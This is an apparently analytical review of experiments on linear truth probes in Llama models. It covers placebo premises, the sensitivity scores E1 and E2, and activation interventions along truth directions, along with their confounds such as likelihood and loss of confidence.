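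## Irrelevant premises and interventions as checks

Measuring a premise's effect requires a control, like the placebo in a drug trial, because adding any text to a prompt can change a probe's reading. An extra sentence moves the hypothesis further from the start of the prompt, gives attention more tokens to draw on, and puts one more "is correct" before the hypothesis. Averaging the two versions of each hypothesis removes changes that both versions share. But the average would still change if, for example, extra text lowered the model's confidence across the board.

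Schouten and colleagues use two kinds of placebo. A scrambled premise, q̃, replaces the letters of the original premise with random ones. An unrelated premise, q′, is a meaningful sentence that comes from elsewhere. The error scores are

E1 = | (p(h; q̃) − p(h)) / PE |

E2 = | (p(h; q′) − p(h)) / PE |

In an item about fog, scrambling turns "Fog is made of water droplets" into "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk". In the item about a tree's trunk, one of the unrelated premises is "Role means function". A score of 0 means the placebo had no effect, and a score of 1 means it had as large an effect as the real premise.

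Scrambling a premise keeps the frame, the number of words and their lengths, but removes the meaning and any words the premise shares with the hypothesis. A language model usually splits random letters into more tokens than ordinary words, so the scrambled premise usually has more tokens than the original. Unrelated premises are closer to normal text, but it is harder to guarantee they are irrelevant.

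### Making sure that a premise is irrelevant

In SNLI, an unrelated premise is the description from another randomly chosen pair. One such description mentions a man with a hammer, and the hypothesis after it is that the men are playing badminton. If both sentences were about the same picture, the hammer would be evidence against badminton. To avoid this, the hypothesis in the prompts is always about picture A, while the placebo descriptions, scrambled or unrelated, are about an unrelated picture B.

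The drawback is that the model has to keep track of which picture each sentence describes. If it treats the hammer as part of picture A, E2 counts this confusion as sensitivity to irrelevant text. An experimenter could test for this confusion by moving an item's own description to picture B. Calling "Four children are playing in some water" a correct description of B shouldn't change the model's judgment of whether the children in A are wet. The words are the same as in the real premise, so any change would come from word matching or from confusing the pictures.

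For EntailmentBank, Schouten and colleagues use the dataset's own distractors, which are sentences that its makers ranked as possibly relevant but annotators didn't choose as premises. They are a harder control than random sentences because they share the question's topic and often its words, so the model has to distinguish useful information from merely related information.

Some distractors are useful, though. For one question about which parts of the water cycle form sinkholes, the right answer is "precipitation and infiltration". The distractors state that rainfall means precipitation and that more rainfall speeds up chemical weathering. A reader who knows that weathering dissolves rock has a reason to favour the right answer, but E2 would count doing so as an error. The number of statements also changes in four of the five sample items that the paper prints, where three distractors replace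 two premises.

### How much irrelevant text changes the readings

This table gives E1 and then E2 for the most accurate layer of each method:

| Method | Premises in training | EntailmentBank, 7B | SNLI, 7B | EntailmentBank, 13B | SNLI, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | – | 0.96, 0.90 | 0.89, 0.88 | 1.38, 1.18 | 1.25, 1.10 |
| Logistic regression | none | 1.04, 0.90 | 0.91, 1.13 | 1.80, 1.45 | 1.07, 1.07 |
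| Mass-mean | none | 0.68, 0.79 | 0.91, 1.06 | 1.48, 1.20 | 0.92, 0.97 |
| CCR | none | 1.04, 1.22 | 0.93, 1.02 | 1.67, 1.38 | 0.87, 1.03 |
| Logistic regression | affirmed | 0.52, 0.58 | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.54, 0.48 | 0.39, 0.54 |
| Mass-mean | affirmed | 0.51, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.64 |
| CCR | affirmed | 0.56, 0.67 | 0.42, 0.53 | 0.79, 0.66 | 0.40, 0.53 |

With no-premise training, most scores on the 7B model are close to 1, so irrelevant text changes the reading about as much as the real premise does. With affirmed-premise training, the scores on that model fall to between 0.42 and 0.67. The larger model isn't consistently better. On EntailmentBank, logistic regression trained without premises has an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45, so random letters have nearly twice the effect of the science facts.

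The useful distractors can't explain most of this, because random letters, which contain no information about sinkholes, change the readings about as much as related sentences do. On the 7B model with affirmed-premise training, E2 is only 0.06 to 0.11 higher than E1 on EntailmentBank, and on the 13B model it is lower than E1 for every method.

Sensitivity to irrelevant text depends somewhat on the layer. On SNLI, logistic regression trained with affirmed premises is 95 per cent accurate on the 7B model in both layer 16 and layer 26, but E1 falls from 0.47 in layer 16 to 0.38 in layer 26, and E2 falls from 0.61 to 0.48. An experimenter who chooses a layer by accuracy alone may therefore end up with a more sensitive probe than necessary.

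High scores don't mean that the whole premise effect is a placebo effect, because E1 and E2 don't depend on whether a reading rises or falls. For example, if random letters raised half of the readings by 0.15 and lowered the other half by 0.15, while real premises raised every entailed reading by 0.15, both scores would be 1. But the average placebo effect would be zero and the average premise effect would be 0.15. The premise effect would then be unreliable for a single pair but still informative when averaged over many pairs. The published results don't include average readings after irrelevant premises, which would show whether the placebo effects cancel.

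### Scores that improve without better readings

E1 and E2 can fall just because the real premise has a larger effect. For logistic regression on EntailmentBank, the estimate of premise effects from E4 used earlier can help to tell whether this happened. Multiplying each estimated premise effect by E1 and E2 gives rough sizes for the changes after irrelevant text:

| Model | Premises in training | Premise effect, entailed | Change after scrambled premises | Change after unrelated premises |
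|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 7B | affirmed | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 13B | none | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 13B | affirmed | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

On these estimates, affirmed-premise training improves the scores by doubling the probe's response to real premises on the 7B model and tripling it on the 13B model. It doesn't make the probe less sensitive to irrelevant text. The 13B model's very high scores would likewise come from a small response to real premises, since irrelevant text seems to change the probe's readings slightly less on that model than on the 7B model.

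Schouten and colleagues don't report these changes directly, and the third row is especially uncertain. An E3 calculated from its averages would be near zero, but the reported E3 is 0.63, so the effects must vary a lot between items. Publishing the undivided changes would resolve this uncertainty.

### Whether the probe or the model is at fault

A probe might respond to random letters because the model's representation of truth changes, or because the probe's direction also picks up something unrelated to truth. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They argue that using several methods reduces the risk that the results come from a flaw in one of them. They also point out that irrelevant text distracted models in earlier tests that used the models' answers rather than probes.

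The first argument is limited because the methods are similar. Each fits a single linear direction to the same kind of sentence at the same position, and none is trained on irrelevant premises. If a feature such as "the text so far makes sense" overlaps with truth in the activations, every method could pick it up.

The model's own output gives more direct evidence that the model itself is at fault, because it requires no fitted direction and still scores about 0.9 on the 7B model and above 1 on the 13B model. But the probes may also be at fault. On EntailmentBank, both logistic-regression probes for the 13B model read layer 17, so they receive exactly the same activations. One has an E1 of 1.80 and the other 0.54, a difference that can only come from the probes.

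*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes on models in deceptive contexts, recommends scoring one fixed direction in every condition and reporting its scores alongside those of probes refitted for each condition. The premise experiments keep each direction fixed across conditions but don't include a probe fitted on hypotheses that follow irrelevant text.

Fitting a new direction to the prompts with random letters would help to explain a drop in accuracy. If accuracy fell with the old direction and recovered with the new one, the information would still be present, and the old direction would have failed to detect it. If refitting didn't help, the irrelevant text would probably have disrupted the model's judgment. A successful refit still wouldn't show that the model uses the information the new direction detects.

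### Five kinds of random context

*How Context Shapes Truth*, the study that compares truth vectors with and without context, uses a wider range of placebos:

- random characters
- random English words in random order
- "salad", which is grammatical but makes no sense, like "colorless green ideas sleep furiously"
- random paragraphs from Wikipedia
- contexts that belong to other statements in the same dataset

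The first four kinds have as many words as the relevant context they replace. For each kind, the study subtracts the angle after random context from the angle after relevant context, and does the same for relative length. A positive difference in angle means relevant context turned the truth vector further than random context did. All these comparisons use the final layer.

The choice of placebo can change the result a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B, contexts that conflict with stored knowledge turn the vector 22 degrees further than random characters do, but only 13 degrees further than contexts taken from other statements. About 9 of the 22 degrees therefore seem to come from reading meaningful text of the same kind, whether or not it is relevant.

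The study concludes that larger models distinguish relevant from random context mainly by angle, and smaller ones by length. Each model has 40 comparisons, because each of eight datasets is paired with each of five placebos. The table below counts the comparisons in which relevant context had a significantly larger effect. The middle column of counts uses a stricter threshold to account for the large number of tests.

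| Model | Larger angle | Larger angle, stricter threshold | Larger length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 18 | 27 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27 | 21 | 26 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 3 | 29 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7 | 1 | 39 |

The counts support the conclusion about smaller models better than the one about larger models. Llama and Mistral show the difference in length about as often as in angle, so it would be more accurate to say the larger models use both. Because there are only two models of each size, all from different families, the pattern might also have causes other than size.

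There are exceptions on both sides. At the ordinary significance threshold, conflicting contexts turn the vector further than all five placebos even in SmolLM. In Llama, contexts that agree with stored knowledge turn the vector 7 to 10 degrees less than salad, Wikipedia paragraphs or contexts from other statements, though they lengthen it more. The two legal datasets often show no difference, and company descriptions turn Llama's vector less than any placebo does. These texts score 7 and 11 on a readability scale where lower means harder to read, while the other datasets score about 40 to 57. The study suggests that the models may struggle to extract anything useful from them.

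### Subtracting a placebo of the same polarity

Premise experiments could subtract a placebo too. Schouten and colleagues divide the placebo's effect by the premise effect, which shows how large the problem is but doesn't correct for it. The sample data include scrambled and unrelated premises in two versions, one called "correct" and one called "incorrect", so an experimenter could match each real premise with a placebo of the same polarity:

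- adjusted premise effect: p(h; q⁺) − p(h; q̃⁺)
- adjusted negated-premise effect: p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q̃⁻)

Suppose the readings for an entailed hypothesis are:

| | "Correct" | "Incorrect" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real premise | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Scrambled premise | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Difference | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With a baseline of 0.55, the ordinary premise effect is 0.25, but 0.07 of it also appears after random letters. The contrast shrinks even more, from 0.20 to 0.08, because most of it came from the words "correct" and "incorrect" themselves, regardless of what they described. Matching the polarity reveals this, since the adjusted contrast would still have been 0.20 if the experimenter had used only scrambled premises called "correct".

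Unrelated premises have a further advantage on EntailmentBank. The distractors are generally true, so calling one "incorrect" produces a false line, as it does with a real premise. Subtracting their effect therefore removes any general loss of confidence after a falsehood, as well as the effect of the word "incorrect". The experimenter would first have to discard the distractors that bear on the answer. Scrambled premises lack this advantage because a line about random letters is neither true nor false in the usual sense.

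On SNLI, the same subtraction could help explain why denying a description raises the readings of entailed hypotheses. The rise was 0.26 for logistic regression trained with affirmed premises on the 7B model. The premise effect there is about 0.42 and E2 is 0.61, so an unrelated description also moves the reading by about 0.26, up or down. If unrelated descriptions called "incorrect" raised entailed readings and lowered contradicted ones, they would be strengthening the cues in the hypotheses' wording. If their effects averaged to zero, the rise after a denial would depend on the denied description's content.

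Subtracting a placebo reading adds that reading's random variation to the result. Averaging over several scrambled versions of each premise reduces this variation. Subtracting dot products also works better than subtracting probabilities, because a probability near 0 or 1 can't get much closer to that limit and effects on probabilities don't simply add up.

### Moving a premise along the truth direction

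Even a well-matched placebo has different words from the real premise. In their second experiment, Schouten and colleagues keep the premise's wording and change its activations. They use Llama 2 13B, EntailmentBank and the directions from affirmed-premise training.

The model reads a prompt whose premises are all called "correct". In layers 8 to 14, the experimenters subtract the truth direction θ from the activations at the word "correct" and at the full stop after it, for the premises only. The model then processes the rest of the prompt as usual, and the probe reads the hypothesis. The effect is

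p(h; do(q⁺ − θ)) − p(h; q⁺)

where "do" marks a change that the experimenter makes inside the model.

The method comes from Marks and Tegmark, who scale θ so that adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one, as judged by the probe. For a mass-mean probe, the length of θ is then the distance between the two averages. Schouten and colleagues use this length for every method, so the shifts differ only in direction. Since a layer mostly adds to the vector it receives, shifts in successive layers can accumulate, and the total change may be larger than a single shift.

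Moving the affirmed premises towards false lowered the readings of entailed hypotheses and raised those of contradicted ones. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. The logistic-regression direction had a smaller effect than the mass-mean and CCR directions, although its probe was the most accurate of the three.

For comparison, changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the text lowers this model's entailed readings by 0.28 for mass-mean and 0.26 for CCR, using each method's most accurate layer. The intervention therefore has at most just over a third of that effect. This is unsurprising, because the words inside the quotation marks keep their original activations and can still influence the hypothesis directly.

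The intervention adds evidence about cause. Rewording a premise changes its tokens, likelihood and truth together, and any of these could affect the reading. The intervention leaves the text unchanged, so word matching and the repetition of "incorrect" can't explain the change in the reading. The premise's position along θ must affect how the model represents the hypothesis. Schouten and colleagues conclude that truth directions are part of how the model draws inferences from its context.

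### Intervening and measuring with the same direction

The experiment uses θ both to move the premise and to read the hypothesis, so attention could change the reading without any inference by copying part of the shift from the premise to the hypothesis. The results count against this. A copied shift would affect the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of the hypothesis alike and mostly cancel when the probe averages them. It also wouldn't lower entailed readings while raising contradicted ones.

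A general loss of confidence is harder to rule out. Before the intervention, entailed readings are high and contradicted ones are low, so anything that disrupts the model could push both towards 0.5. A shift of the same size along the logistic regression direction had a weaker effect, which is some evidence against this explanation. A stronger test would be to shift the premises in a random direction, or to shift unrelated premises along θ. If the model is drawing an inference from the premise, neither shift should change the reading much.

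In the reverse test, Schouten and colleagues added θ to premises called "incorrect" to move them towards true. After negated premises, the mass-mean probe's entailed and contradicted readings average 0.58 and 0.42. The test is useful because success would move these readings further apart, which a loss of confidence can't do. The paper gives the result only as a graph in an appendix, without reporting numbers or discussing it in the text. The graph's scale runs from −0.10 to 0.10, so the changes were probably no larger than in the main test.

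The intervention also can't show that θ represents truth. If θ represented how likely a sentence is, or whether it will be called correct later in the text, moving a premise along θ could affect the hypothesis in the same way, and a probe using θ would register the change. Measuring the effect on the model's answers, as Marks and Tegmark did, avoids using θ for both the intervention and the measurement.

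Even a successful intervention doesn't identify what the direction represents. Marks and Tegmark fitted another mass-mean direction on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. Adding it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements closed 70 per cent of the gap between the model's outputs for false and true statements, compared with 77 per cent for the direction fitted on statements about cities. The test statements were translations of Spanish words, where likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95, which may explain why the likelihood direction worked so well.

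An experimenter could separate truth from likelihood by repeating the premise intervention on items where the two conflict. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but "France" is the likely ending. If moving premises along a likelihood direction changed the hypothesis readings as much as moving them along θ did, the original result would be weak evidence that θ represents truth rather than likelihood.
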